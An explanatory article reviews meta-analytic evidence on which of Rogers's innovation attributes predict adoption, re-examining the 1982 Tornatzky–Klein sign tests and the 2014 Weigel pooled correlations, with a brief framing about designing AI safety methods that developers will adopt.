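# Which Attributes of an Innovation Predict Its Adoption: The Meta-Analytic Evidence and Its Use in Designing AI Safety Methods

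## The five attributes and how their link to adoption is measured

Diffusion research is the study of how new ideas, tools and practices spread among the people who could use them. It is useful to anyone who designs safety methods, which are techniques, tools or procedures meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. A safety method can prevent harm only if developers use it, and they may not use it even if it works well. Diffusion research can help explain why developers might build one method into their daily work and ignore another that works equally well.

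The best-known general answer to which attributes predict adoption comes from Everett Rogers's textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. In the fifth edition, Rogers (2003) defines diffusion as the process by which news of an innovation spreads through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is anything that seems new to the person considering it. Adoption is the decision to make full use of it, which goes further than intending to adopt but does not require continued use.

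Rogers's standard example of a good idea left unused is citrus juice as a remedy for scurvy. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, scurvy had killed 110 of 278 men by the halfway point of the voyage. A naval physician, James Lind, confirmed the effect in 1747, yet the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. Rogers attributed the delay to competing remedies, each with its own supporters, and to Lind's modest standing in naval medicine, reasons that have little to do with how well the juice worked.

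### The five attributes

Rogers held that people judge an innovation on five attributes and that these judgements help explain how fast it spreads. A household that cooks with gas and is thinking of buying an induction hob (an electric cooktop that uses a magnetic field to heat the pan itself) illustrates all five.

*Relative advantage* is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. The hob boils water faster and has no open flame. Rogers included prestige, convenience and satisfaction as well as money, so a household that wants the hob because it looks modern also sees a relative advantage in it.

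*Compatibility* is how well the innovation seems to fit the adopter's values, past experience and needs. An induction hob heats only magnetic pans, and a cook who has always judged heat by the height of the flame has to give up the habit.

*Complexity* is how hard the innovation seems to understand and use. A touch panel with a child lock and error codes makes the hob seem harder to use. Complexity is the only one of the five attributes expected to lower adoption, and many researchers measure its reverse, ease of use.

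*Trialability* is the degree to which a person can try the innovation on a small scale before committing to it. The household can try induction cooking for a month with a portable single-ring plate, but installing a built-in hob requires an electrician and a hole in the worktop. Rogers cited a 1943 study by Ryan and Gross, in which every Iowa farmer who adopted hybrid seed corn had first planted it on part of his land.

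*Observability* is how visible the innovation's use and results are to other people. A solar water heater on a roof is more observable than a hob, which only guests see. Rogers reported that in California solar water heaters often appear three or four to a block, while many other blocks have none. He took this clustering as evidence that observability encourages adoption, but it could also arise because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and roofs.

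Rogers thought relative advantage and compatibility were especially important among the five attributes. Tornatzky and Klein (1982), in *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, had already pooled the early tests of the link between attributes and adoption and found that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity were the most consistent predictors.

The attributes overlap more than their definitions suggest. If the household must buy new pans, that could count as a poor fit with what it owns or as a cost that reduces the hob's advantage. Rogers (1983), in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, acknowledged that each attribute is somewhat correlated with the other four. He cited a survey of one hundred high school principals in which Holloway could not clearly separate relative advantage from compatibility. Across several such surveys, including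 some of teachers and farmers, trialability and observability had the weakest support as distinct dimensions.

### Why perceptions, and how researchers record them

All five definitions concern how the innovation seems to a potential adopter. Rogers said explicitly that adoption depends on the adopter's own rating of an innovation, not an expert's. His main illustration is a campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of two hundred families, where a health worker spent two years urging housewives to boil drinking water. She concentrated on twenty-one families, visited each of them between fifteen and twenty-five times, and won over eleven. A bacteriologist would plainly see the advantage of boiled water, but the villagers believed that only the sick should drink it, so the practice looked to them like an admission of illness.

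Not everyone accepted that researchers must measure perceptions. The economist Zvi Griliches used profitability alone, without asking farmers for their opinions, to account for about 30 percent of the variation in how fast hybrid corn spread across American districts and states. Rogers replied that profit matters a good deal but that it was "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the only predictors. The dispute matters to designers because they can change a method's actual cost or speed, but can affect perceptions only through such changes or through how people hear about the method.

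Researchers usually measure perceptions by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. In *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation*, Moore and Benbasat (1991) built such a questionnaire for office computers, which they called personal work stations, or PWS. One of their statements on relative advantage is "Using a PWS enables me to accomplish tasks more quickly." Respondents mark one of seven points between "extremely disagree" and "extremely agree". The same statement could be used for the hob by replacing "a PWS" with "the hob".

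Moore and Benbasat found that few existing scales were valid and reliable enough, so they built their questionnaire by pooling old and new statements and having judges sort them into categories over four rounds. They treated statements that the judges placed inconsistently as suspect, along with some of the original definitions. After three field tests, the questionnaire had 38 statements in eight scales, with a short form of 25 statements.

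Moore and Benbasat turned Rogers's five attributes into eight scales. They divided observability into *visibility*, which is whether people see the innovation around them, and *result demonstrability*, which is whether they can tell what it achieves and explain this to others. A computer on every desk is highly visible even if nobody can say what good it does. They also added *image*, the standing a person gains by using the innovation, which Rogers had counted within relative advantage, and *voluntariness*, how free people feel to refuse. Voluntariness describes the adopter's situation more than the innovation, and it matters wherever an employer makes the decision.

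The wording of some of Moore and Benbasat's statements limits what later studies can show. Their compatibility statements concern fit with a person's work and working style, so they leave out most of the "values" in Rogers's definition. One visibility statement is about whether there are computers on many desks in the organization. Agreement with it partly reflects how many people have already adopted, so its correlation with adoption is to some degree a correlation of adoption with itself.

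### Correlations and pooled correlations

Once researchers have ratings, they compare them with adoption, usually by calculating a correlation. A correlation, written *r*, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. Suppose five households rate the hob's advantage at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rate their own likelihood of buying it, in the same order, at 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The correlation is .40. Its square is .16, which means the two ratings share 16 percent of their variance.

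A correlation of .40 can still be useful. If half of 100 households rate the hob highly and 50 of the 100 buy one, a correlation of .40 between a high rating and a purchase means that 35 of the 50 households that rated it highly bought it, compared with 15 of the other 50.

More seriously, the five-household example is too small to give a reliable correlation. Dropping the first household, which sees little advantage in the hob but expects to buy it anyway, raises the correlation to .98. Correlations from small samples vary widely by chance, which statisticians call sampling error. A meta-analysis reduces this error by pooling many studies, normally giving larger ones more weight. If three studies of 50, 150 and 300 people report correlations of .60, .50 and .30, the plain average is .47. The average weighted by number of people is (.60 × 50 + .50 × 150 + .30 × 300) / 500, or .39, which is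 lower because the largest study found the weakest link.

Measurement error is a separate problem. People answer carelessly or read a statement in different ways, and this noise usually pulls the observed correlation towards zero. If researchers know the reliability of each scale, roughly the share of its variation that is not noise, they can estimate the correlation without this error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is .40 and both reliabilities are .80, the corrected correlation is .40 / .80, or .50. Not every meta-analysis makes this correction, so a "corrected correlation" in one article may be a different quantity from a "corrected correlation" in another. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems Research* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014), for example,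 used a "bare-bones" method, which corrects for sampling error only.

Neither correction removes common-method bias. When the same person rates both the hob's advantage and the likelihood of buying it in one sitting, a cheerful mood or a wish to seem consistent can push both answers up. The correlation is then too high before any correction, and dividing it by .80 raises it further. Averaging fifty such correlations does not remove the inflation. Meta-analysts also cannot include studies that went unpublished because they found nothing, although Weigel and colleagues tried to limit this problem by searching conference papers and dissertations as well as journals.

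A pooled correlation usually comes with one of two kinds of interval, which readers easily confuse. Suppose a meta-analyst pools 25 studies of 100 people each and finds an average correlation of .40, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a study's result from the average) of .22.

A *confidence interval* expresses uncertainty about the average. The standard error of the average is .22 divided by the square root of 25, which is .044, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .31 to .49. The interval narrows as studies are added, and with thousands it would have close to zero width.

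A *credibility interval* describes how much the true correlation varies between settings. Sampling error alone would give the correlations from studies of this size a standard deviation of about .08. Removing it from the observed standard deviation of .22 (by subtracting the squares, .22² - .08², and taking the root) leaves about .20, which reflects real differences between settings. The 80 percent credibility interval then runs from about .14 to .66, so in one setting in ten the true correlation lies below .14. More studies would estimate this range more precisely but would not narrow it. Someone about to launch an innovation in one setting should look at the credibility interval first, because the true correlation there may be far from the average.

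### Comparing people and comparing innovations

Almost everything so far has concerned one hob and many households. The correlation in such a study helps explain why some people adopt a given innovation and others do not. It doesn't necessarily explain why some innovations are adopted by more people than others. The invented figures below cover three kitchen appliances, with ten households for each and ratings from 1 to 7.

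| Appliance | Households that bought it | Advantage, as buyers rate it | Advantage, as non-buyers rate it | Advantage, average of all ten | Trialability, as buyers rate it | Trialability, as non-buyers rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction hob | 2 of 10 | 7 | 5 | 5.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pressure cooker | 5 of 10 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Air fryer | 8 of 10 | 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 6 |

For each of the three appliances, buyers rate the relative advantage two points higher than non-buyers do. A study of any one appliance would therefore correctly find that relative advantage predicts which people buy it. Across the appliances, the pattern reverses, since the hob has the highest average rating and the fewest buyers. Buyers and non-buyers of the hob agree that it is hard to try, so a study of the hob alone would find no link between trialability and adoption, even though sales rise with trialability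 across the three appliances.

*Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014), a review of 226 publications, describes a similar case, an Egyptian study of ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards. The study left out trialability because a firm cannot test a whole management system in parts. That made sense for comparing Egyptian firms. But if no firm can try ISO 9000 in parts, that may be one reason it spreads more slowly than a standard that firms can try, and a study of ISO 9000 alone could not detect this effect.

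The designer of a safety method needs the comparison between innovations, because the designer decides what the method is like but has little control over which developers are enthusiasts. When two developers rate the same method differently, the difference must come from the developers' experience, workload or taste for new tools. A study of one innovation can guide design only if we also assume that raising everybody's rating would raise everybody's adoption. That assumption fails if, for example, a liking for gadgets leads people both to rate them highly and to buy them.

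Unfortunately, most of the literature does the opposite. Rogers complained in 1983 that researchers had put great effort into studying differences between people and very little into differences between innovations. Three decades later, Kapoor and colleagues found that over 85 percent of the publications they reviewed dealt with a single innovation. Most, including 78 percent of those on relative advantage, were also retrospective, meaning that researchers collected ratings after people had already decided. A household that has bought a hob has had time to discover its merits and has some reason to defend the purchase. Rogers called such work "postdiction". He wanted researchers to measure perceptions first and adoption later, and he pointed out that the innovation itself may change in between. A pocket calculator cost about $250 in 1972 and about $10 a few years later, so a rating from 1972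 described what was nearly a different product.

Comparing innovations has its own weakness, because the sample size is then the number of innovations. The table contains thirty households but only three appliances, and with three cases almost any attribute can correlate with sales by chance. The appliances also differ in price, age and advertising, which could also explain differences in sales. A convincing study needs dozens of innovations, and few adopters will answer a questionnaire about each one. A researcher can ask experts for the ratings instead, but then the study no longer measures the perceptions of the people who decide whether to adopt, which are the subject of Rogers's theory.

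## The 1982 meta-analysis by Tornatzky and Klein

Researchers who study only relative advantage, compatibility and complexity often justify the choice by citing Tornatzky and Klein's meta-analysis. Tornatzky and Klein reviewed 75 articles on how the characteristics of innovations relate to adoption and to implementation (what an organization does with an innovation after deciding to adopt it). They compared the articles' methods with a hypothetical ideal and tested how consistently each characteristic was associated with adoption. The tests are simple enough to redo by hand, and the results are less reliable than the meta-analysis's reputation suggests.

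### Thirty characteristics

Only five of the thirty characteristics on Tornatzky and Klein's list were Rogers's attributes. Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014) report in *Innovation Adoption Attributes* that the other 25 ranged from cost, riskiness and reliability to unusual ones such as "mechanical attraction" and "association with major enterprise".

Many of the thirty attributes overlap. Ease of operation is the opposite of complexity, and an adopter would probably rate "payoff" and "profitability" the same. The list also had separate entries for divisibility and communicability, the names Rogers used in his 1962 edition for roughly what he later called trialability and observability. Some of the early evidence on trialability may therefore have been counted under divisibility.

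Tornatzky and Klein spread 75 articles thinly across 30 categories. Kapoor and colleagues examined 129 later publications that cited Rogers and found that 17 of the 30 categories, including profitability, reliability and flexibility, were not used in any of them as an attribute of an innovation.

### The ideal study

Tornatzky and Klein described the ideal study by seven features, and Kapoor and colleagues explained the reasons for each. The researcher measures the attributes before people decide, so that the decision cannot bias the ratings. The study measures implementation as well as adoption, because adopters can behave very differently after deciding to adopt. The data are quantitative. Another researcher could repeat the measures, which use data collected from participants rather than inferred by the author. The study covers several attributes so that they can be compared, and several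 innovations so that the findings can generalize. The adopter is an organization.

The last feature reflects Tornatzky and Klein's interest in how organizations innovate more than study quality, so a study of farmers could be just as good. A study with the other six features takes a lot of work. For example, a researcher might ask managers at 200 hospitals to rate a dozen new devices on several attributes, then return two years later to record which devices each hospital had bought and how many wards were using them.

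Most of the research available in 1982 fell well short of this standard. The studies were mostly retrospective, and those of communicability had the worst record. According to Kapoor and colleagues, studies of cost tended to cover more attributes and more innovations than the rest, and most studies of social approval (the status that adopters gain among their peers) covered ten or more innovations. The early literature therefore included some comparisons between innovations, though they were a small part of it.

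### Counting plus and minus signs

Tornatzky and Klein tested consistency with a sign test, which considers only whether each correlation is positive or negative and ignores its size. Guzzo, Jackson and Katzell use the term "box score" for a review that tallies how often studies support a proposition. Tornatzky and Klein also calculated how likely each tally would be if the attribute had no connection with adoption. According to Weigel and colleagues, Tornatzky and Klein assumed that positive and negative correlations would then be equally common, like heads and tails in tosses of a fair coin.

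Tornatzky and Klein had five correlations for relative advantage, all positive. If each were independently as likely to be negative as positive, the chance of all five being positive would be (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about .031, which is the p-value they reported.

Tornatzky and Klein had 13 correlations for compatibility and reported a p-value of .046, which is enough to work out how many were positive. Thirteen coin tosses can fall in 8,192 ways, and 378 of those have ten or more heads (286 with ten, 78 with eleven, 13 with twelve and one with thirteen). Dividing 378 by 8,192 gives .046. Nine positive correlations would have given .133 and eleven would have given .011, so exactly ten of the 13 must have been positive.

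The expected sign for complexity is negative, and six of the seven correlations were negative. Seven correlations can have 128 combinations of signs, of which seven have exactly six negatives and one has seven. If both signs were equally likely, the chance of at least six negatives would therefore be 8/128, or .0625, which Tornatzky and Klein gave as .062.

For each result, the table adds a two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided results in the unexpected direction. The last column shows what the one-sided p-value would be if one study's result had the opposite sign.

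| Attribute | Correlations | With the expected sign | p-value (one-sided) | p-value (two-sided) | One-sided p-value if one study had gone the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | 5 | 5 | .031 | .062 | .188 |
| Compatibility | 13 | 10 | .046 | .092 | .133 |
| Complexity | 7 | 6 | .062 | .125 | .227 |

### How much the three results can bear

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. The result for complexity is not significant even on the more lenient one-sided test. The results for relative advantage and compatibility are significant, but neither would have been if one study had found a relationship in the opposite direction.

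None of the three attributes is significant on a two-sided test. Tornatzky and Klein could reasonably defend a one-sided test, because Rogers had already predicted the direction of each attribute's effect. But they would still need to correct for the number of tests, since testing twenty irrelevant attributes at the .05 level produces about one significant result by chance. The simplest correction divides .05 by the number of tests. Tornatzky and Klein ran at least four, because they also tested cost and found no significant link, so the threshold should be .0125 or lower, and the smallest of the three p-values is .031.

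Taken together, 21 of the 25 correlations have the sign that Rogers predicted. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 21 or more would match his predictions about once in 2,200 tries. The correlations are not fully independent, because a study that measures several attributes contributes several correlations from the same respondents, and the calculation leaves out cost, which did worse. Even so, the 1982 data give fair support to the broad idea that attributes of this kind go together with adoption, though very little to a ranking of the attributes.

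One reason is that whether an attribute can pass a sign test depends largely on how many studies are available. Four positive correlations out of four have a p-value of 1/16, or .0625, so an attribute with fewer than five correlations cannot reach .05, however strong its link with adoption. More studies also help above that minimum. Suppose each study of an attribute has an 80 percent chance of finding a positive correlation. With five studies, the attribute passes only if all five correlations are positive, which happens 33 percent of the time. With 13 studies, it needs only ten positive correlations and passes 75 percent of the time.

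Weigel and colleagues give no p-value from the 1982 meta-analysis for trialability or observability, noting that a lack of data made the calculation impossible. Since nobody could test these two attributes against the other three in 1982, their absence from the top three is not evidence that they matter less.

Missing data also affect the finding on complexity. Tornatzky and Klein found 21 studies of this attribute, but only seven reported enough to extract a correlation. The other fourteen could have weakened or strengthened the result. If they had split evenly between positive and negative, 13 of the 21 correlations would have been negative, with a p-value of .19. If twelve of the fourteen had been negative, the same proportion as in the seven known results, the p-value would have been below .001.

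Finally, a sign test uses only the direction of each correlation, not its size, so a correlation of .02 from thirty farmers counts as much as one of .60 from six hundred. Weigel and colleagues write that their pooled correlation for compatibility is slightly larger than the effect size found in 1982, but for 1982 their table lists a number of correlations and a p-value, neither of which is an effect size. Only later meta-analyses estimated effect sizes, including their own, which pooled 58 studies.

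### How a gap in the data turned into a finding

Later researchers mostly remembered the top three attributes and forgot how the article had arrived at them. Kapoor and colleagues found many studies that cited the 1982 article to justify leaving out trialability and observability. Lai, in a 1997 study of ISDN (a standard for digital telephone lines), claimed that Tornatzky and Klein had shown that only the three attributes were relevant. Zhu and colleagues, in a 2006 study of European companies, dropped complexity as well. They kept cost, saying that Tornatzky and Klein had identified it as one of the factors most often linked to diffusion, although cost had failed its test in the 1982 article.

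Of the 226 publications that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, 225 dealt with compatibility and only 141 with trialability. The gap is much wider among publications with usable statistics, with 43 for compatibility, seven for trialability and five for observability. Evidence on trialability is still scarce partly because earlier researchers found little and stopped looking for it.

Some authors had a better reason for leaving out trialability. Li and colleagues omitted it from a 2011 study of online sales channels because most of the small firms they studied already knew of peers that used one. They followed Rogers, who thought trials matter most to early adopters because they have nobody else's experience to go on. If he was right, studies of products already in wide use will tend to find a weak effect of trialability, which will be a poor guide for anyone launching something new.

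### Downs and Mohr on unstable effects

Even with plentiful data, there would have been a question about whether any attribute predicts adoption everywhere. George Downs and Lawrence Mohr had argued six years earlier, in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Innovation* (1976), that researchers are unlikely to find the same relationship between an attribute and adoption across a wide range of organizations. If they were right, we should expect contradictory findings, and there may be no such attribute to find.

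For example, Chang, Wang and Kao, whom Kapoor and colleagues cite, suggested in 2010 that some companies welcome a certain amount of complexity in the systems they share with their partners because it keeps rivals out. For those companies, complexity would encourage adoption. In the companion review, Kapoor and colleagues describe a study of information technology among healthcare professionals, in which Yi and colleagues concluded that the prospect of a better image does little to attract people whose standing is already high. Technology that appeals to junior staff because it confers status may therefore not appeal to senior physicians.

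The three negative correlations for compatibility may come from organizations in which a close fit discourages adoption, perhaps because the managers want change, but they may equally be noise. If the true correlation were .15 in every organization and each study had sampled forty people, about 18 percent of the studies, or two or three in 13, would find a negative correlation by chance. The sign test cannot distinguish a weak effect that is the same everywhere from a strong one that sometimes reverses. If the effect is weak and stable, better compatibility helps a little wherever the innovation goes, but if it sometimes reverses, the designer has to find out whether a close fit would help or hurt adoption by a particular customer.

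Downs and Mohr also complained that researchers seldom measured adoption precisely. The most common measure was the date on which an organization first adopted the innovation, and the next most common was whether it had adopted the innovation at all. A hospital that puts one new infusion pump in one ward would count the same as a hospital that replaces every pump it owns. If cost hardly affects the purchase of a single pump but decides whether a hospital buys three hundred, two sound studies could reach opposite conclusions about cost only because they defined adoption differently. Tornatzky and Klein wanted data on implementation to address the same weakness.

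### The same coding, three decades later

Kapoor and colleagues checked whether later researchers had come any closer to the ideal study. They began with 2,073 publications from 1996 to mid-2011 that cited Rogers, could download 1,365, and kept the 226 that used his attributes. One coder classified these with a slightly adapted version of Tornatzky and Klein's scheme. The table gives the results for the 216 publications on relative advantage. The results for the other attributes are similar.

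| Feature | Ideal in 1982 | Publications on relative advantage, 1996–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of ratings | Before the decision | 25 before (12%), 169 after (78%) |
| Outcome | Adoption and implementation | 15 recorded both (7%) |
| Type of data | Quantitative | 123 purely quantitative (57%) |
| Source of ratings | Repeatable measures, data from participants | 71 relied on the author's inference (33%) |
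| Number of attributes | Several | None used only one |
| Number of innovations | Several | 188 studied one (87%), none studied two or more |
| Adopter | An organization | 141 (65%) |

By Kapoor and colleagues' assessment, the literature met the ideal on three features (quantitative data, several attributes and a focus on organizations) and missed it on the other four. The most striking entry is the zero for studies of multiple innovations. The 28 publications that did not focus on one innovation were mostly literature reviews or general discussions of a sector. In the 1982 meta-analysis, most of the studies of social approval had covered ten or more innovations. This suggests that researchers had almost stopped comparing innovations.

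The count of zero is probably slightly too low. One of the quantitative studies that Kapoor and colleagues mention, by Damanpour and Schneider, looked at public organizations, and Weigel and colleagues describe its subject as "various innovations". There was only one coder, so nobody else could catch such cases. The reviewers also left out a third of the original publications because they could not download them. Still, a few miscoded or missing articles would not change the overall pattern.

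The part of the review that seems to confirm the 1982 ranking is less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues report p-values of .021 for relative advantage, .033 for compatibility, .071 for complexity, .26 for trialability and .51 for observability. They calculated these figures by averaging the p-values that individual studies had published, but they describe them as binomial probabilities, which would be comparable with the sign tests. They also call complexity significant at .071.

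These average p-values add no evidence against trialability and observability, because averaging p-values does not combine the evidence from separate studies. If ten independent studies each find the same positive link with a p-value of .10, together they are strong evidence for it, but the average is still .10. The average for observability also comes from only five studies, so one or two high p-values could have produced it.

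### Ratings given after the decision

Of the four shortcomings, the timing of the ratings most weakens a claim about causes. Suppose a hundred firms hear about a new accounting program, and half of them think highly of it. Parent companies then order fifty of the firms to adopt it, regardless of opinion, so 25 of the fifty adopters had thought highly of the program, as had 25 of the fifty others. The correlation between opinion and adoption is therefore zero.

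A year later, the adopters have learned the program's shortcuts and stopped noticing its faults, and 35 of the fifty now rate it highly. The other fifty firms have grown attached to what they already use, and only 15 of them still rate the new program highly. A researcher who surveys the firms at this point will find a correlation of .40 between perceived advantage and adoption, which is respectable by the standards of this literature. But the correlation is entirely a consequence of adoption, since the ratings played no part in the decision.

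Late ratings can exaggerate or hide an attribute's link to adoption, so we can't correct for them by assuming they always exaggerate it. Practice makes a program seem simpler, so adopters may rate its complexity lower than they did at the start, which exaggerates the link between simplicity and adoption. But some programs look easy in a demonstration and prove hard in daily use. Adopters of such a program will rate its complexity higher than firms that never used it, which can hide a real deterrent effect. Trialability ratings have another problem, because firms that adopted are more likely to know that a trial version existed.

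Retrospective studies can also misclassify people who adopt an innovation and then give it up. If a survey sorts respondents into current users and everyone else, it counts a firm that bought the program and abandoned it after six months as a non-adopter. The firm's low rating is then treated as evidence that perceived advantage leads to adoption, when in fact the firm adopted the program, was disappointed and stopped.

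Studies can measure perceptions before adoption, though this takes time. Valier, McCarthy and Aronson, in *A Primary Study of Attributes of Innovations during the Prediffusion Stage*, tested a model of adoption for the research, development and early trial period, using Linux-based open-source applications. It is not always clear, however, whether a study is predictive. Kapoor and colleagues classed as predictive a study by Jurison that followed users of an integrated office system for three years, starting when the organization installed it. They conceded that it was not predictive in the strictest sense, but counted it because management decided what to purchase after the evaluation. If other studies among the 25 were equally borderline, the true share of predictive studies is below 12 percent.

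Even a predictive study cannot rule out a common cause. For example, people who like gadgets may both rate them highly and buy them. To rule out a common cause, a researcher has to change the attribute itself, such as by offering a free trial to a randomly chosen half of the firms and counting adoptions in both halves. None of the seven features of the ideal study described in the 1982 paper requires such an experiment.

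## Information systems: 58 studies pooled in 2014

The 1982 sign tests could show at most that an attribute tends to go with adoption. By 2014 researchers had published enough correlations to estimate how strong the link is, and Weigel and colleagues did this for information systems, meaning software, online services and other computer technology. They knew of no earlier meta-analysis in their field that covered all five of Rogers's attributes. They also pooled three predictors from the theory of planned behaviour, a general psychological model of how people decide to act. One of these, a favourable attitude towards adopting, had the strongest correlation, at .53, but it is close to an intention to adopt and so gives little guidance on what to build.

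### How 964 works became 58

Weigel and colleagues began with the 964 works that Google Scholar listed as citing Tornatzky and Klein. They searched contents pages, keywords and abstracts for relevant predictors and outcomes, which cut the list to 477. They then read these works and removed any that were not in English, had no data, defined the attributes differently from Rogers, studied something other than information systems, or did not report the correlation between attribute and outcome. This left 58 works, 6 percent of the original list.

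The starting list probably biased the results more than the later cuts did. Many researchers who cite Tornatzky and Klein study only the top three attributes, so a search that begins with those citations will find little on the other two. Weigel and colleagues ended up with 51 correlations for complexity and 11 for trialability. They also missed studies of the same attributes that did not cite the 1982 article. They say their results are robust to such omissions but report no calculation to support this.

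The rule about printed correlations may also have biased the sample toward studies of intention rather than actual adoption, because studies of whether firms bought a system often report odds ratios instead of correlations.

Weigel and colleagues did not apply their information-systems rule strictly. Their 58 works include studies of landscaping services, ISO 9000, consumer durables, energy conservation and a teaching method in Malawian secondary schools. The landscaping study reports a correlation of .94 between compatibility and adoption, so high that the two scales probably measured nearly the same thing, unless the figure is a misprint. This study has little effect on the pooled result for compatibility because it supplied only 94 of more than 9,000 respondents. Studies from outside information systems could affect the trialability results more, because three of the 11 correlations come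 from the studies of durables, energy conservation and Malawian teachers.

### The pooled correlations

Weigel and colleagues weighted each correlation by sample size and corrected for sampling error only. The fifth column shows their estimate of how much the true correlation varies between settings.

| Attribute | Correlations | Combined sample | Pooled correlation | Standard deviation | 80% credibility interval |
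|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 38 | 9,366 | .43 | .19 | .19 to .66 |
| Relative advantage | 32 | 7,303 | .42 | .21 | .15 to .69 |
| Observability | 11 | 4,129 | .38 | .22 | .09 to .66 |
| Trialability | 11 | 3,730 | .32 | .18 | .09 to .55 |
| Complexity | 51 | 12,825 | -.28 | .25 | -.60 to .04 |

These are moderate correlations. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 find a program complicated, 50 find it simple, and 50 adopt it. A correlation of -.28 then means that 32 of the 50 who find it simple adopt it, compared with 18 of the 50 who find it complicated.

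Each credibility interval is the pooled correlation plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations, the range that contains 80 percent of values in a normal distribution. For relative advantage, the pooled correlation is .42 and the standard deviation is .21, so the interval is .42 ± .27, or .15 to .69. The true correlation is therefore below .15 in one setting in ten, which is weak enough that a designer might never notice it.

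For complexity, 1.28 × .25 is .32, so the interval runs from -.60 to .04. It includes zero because the average is closer to zero than for any other attribute and the spread is wider. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about 13 percent are positive, meaning people who find the innovation harder are more likely to adopt it. The individual studies fit this estimate, with 45 negative correlations and six positive. The negative ones range from -.01 for consumer durables to -.78 for e-mail in China.

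Weigel and colleagues concluded that complexity is the only one of the five attributes whose link with adoption does not generalize across studies. Complexity failed narrowly and would have passed, with an interval ending at -.01, if its correlations had the same spread as those for relative advantage.

The treatment of ease of use may also have contributed. When a study had measured ease of use, Weigel and colleagues reversed the sign of the correlation and counted it as complexity. It is easy to make mistakes when reversing signs by hand. There is no evidence that they made any, but if all six positive correlations had the wrong sign, correcting them would change the pooled correlation from -.28 to about -.33.

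### Confidence intervals that are too wide

Weigel and colleagues also report 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages. The interval for relative advantage runs from .20 to .63, which is surprisingly wide for 32 studies and more than 7,000 people.

The cause is a mistake in the formula in their appendix, which multiplies 1.96 by the square root of *s*²/4, where *s* is the standard deviation of the observed correlations. The 4 should be the number of studies, so the formula computes every interval as if only four studies had measured the attribute. The printed intervals match the faulty formula, so the mistake affected the calculations as well as the appendix.

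The correct intervals can be calculated from the printed ones. For relative advantage, the printed interval extends about .215 on either side of the average. Dividing this by .98 (1.96 divided by the square root of 4) gives an observed standard deviation of .22. Dividing .22 by the square root of 32 gives a standard error of .039. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of .08, so the interval should run from .34 to .50.

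| Attribute | Printed 95% confidence interval | Using the actual number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | .24 to .62 | .37 to .49 |
| Relative advantage | .20 to .63 | .34 to .50 |
| Observability | .16 to .60 | .25 to .51 |
| Trialability | .14 to .50 | .21 to .43 |
| Complexity | -.54 to -.03 | -.35 to -.21 |

The mistake makes the averages look far less certain than they are, most of all for complexity, which has the most studies. The corrected interval rules out the possibility, left open by the printed figures, that complexity has almost no average link with adoption. The credibility intervals do not depend on the faulty formula, so the large differences between settings remain.

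### Whether complexity really comes last

Weigel and colleagues suggest that complexity may be the least significant of their predictors. The comparison is not quite fair, because the correlations for different attributes came from different studies. Complexity could have ranked last simply because researchers measured it in settings where every attribute was weakly linked to adoption.

Seven of the 58 studies avoid this problem because each measured all five attributes on the same respondents. The second row of the next table gives their averages, weighted by sample size. The third row leaves out a survey of 666 people about mobile banking in Brazil, which found unusually high correlations of .70 for trialability and .60 for observability.

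| Studies | Compatibility | Relative advantage | Observability | Trialability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available | .43 | .42 | .38 | .32 | -.28 |
| The seven that measured all five | .45 | .42 | .37 | .37 | -.30 |
| The same without the Brazilian survey | .42 | .40 | .31 | .27 | -.30 |

Compatibility and relative advantage are the top two attributes in every row. The order of the other three depends on a single survey. Without it, complexity's link is slightly stronger than trialability's and about as strong as observability's. Leaving out the Brazilian survey also lowers the average of all 11 trialability correlations from .32 to .24.

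These data support ranking compatibility and relative advantage above the other attributes, but they are too limited to rank the others against each other. They also show that trialability and observability, untested in 1982, are linked to adoption.

### Intention and adoption as one outcome

Weigel and colleagues treated intention to adopt and actual adoption as a single outcome, which they called adoption propensity. Some of the studies they included measured neither, such as one on the continued use of a Chinese web portal. Their list of studies does not show which outcome each one measured, so readers cannot separate the studies by outcome.

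This matters if attributes predict intention better than adoption. Suppose two attributes each correlate at .60 with intention and .40 with adoption. If three quarters of the evidence on the first attribute concerns intention, its pooled correlation is .55. If only a quarter of the evidence on the second concerns intention, its pooled correlation is .45. The first would look more important only because researchers had asked about intention more often.

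Later meta-analyses, such as *Intention to use and adoption of IT innovations in organizations* (Chauhan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), have kept the two separate. The largest set of figures comes from *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)* (Blut, Chong and colleagues, 2022). The UTAUT model combines several earlier accounts of why people use technology. Two of its predictors are close to Rogers's attributes. *Performance expectancy* is how much the technology helps people do what they want to do, which is nearly the same as relative advantage. *Effort expectancy* is how easy the technology is to use, so it is the reverse of complexity.

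Blut and colleagues gathered 1,935 independent samples with 737,112 users in 77 countries, and asked 1,258 researchers for unpublished correlations. They found no significant difference between studies that measured performance expectancy under its own name and those that used equivalents such as perceived usefulness. This gives some reason to compare their results with those of Weigel and colleagues, as in the table below. The table shows complexity as ease of use, so all the signs are positive.

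| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Relative advantage | Ease of use | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigel and colleagues | Intention and adoption together | .42 | .28 | .43 |
| Blut and colleagues | Intention | .64 | .51 | .66 |
| Blut and colleagues | Use | .46 | .36 | .44 |

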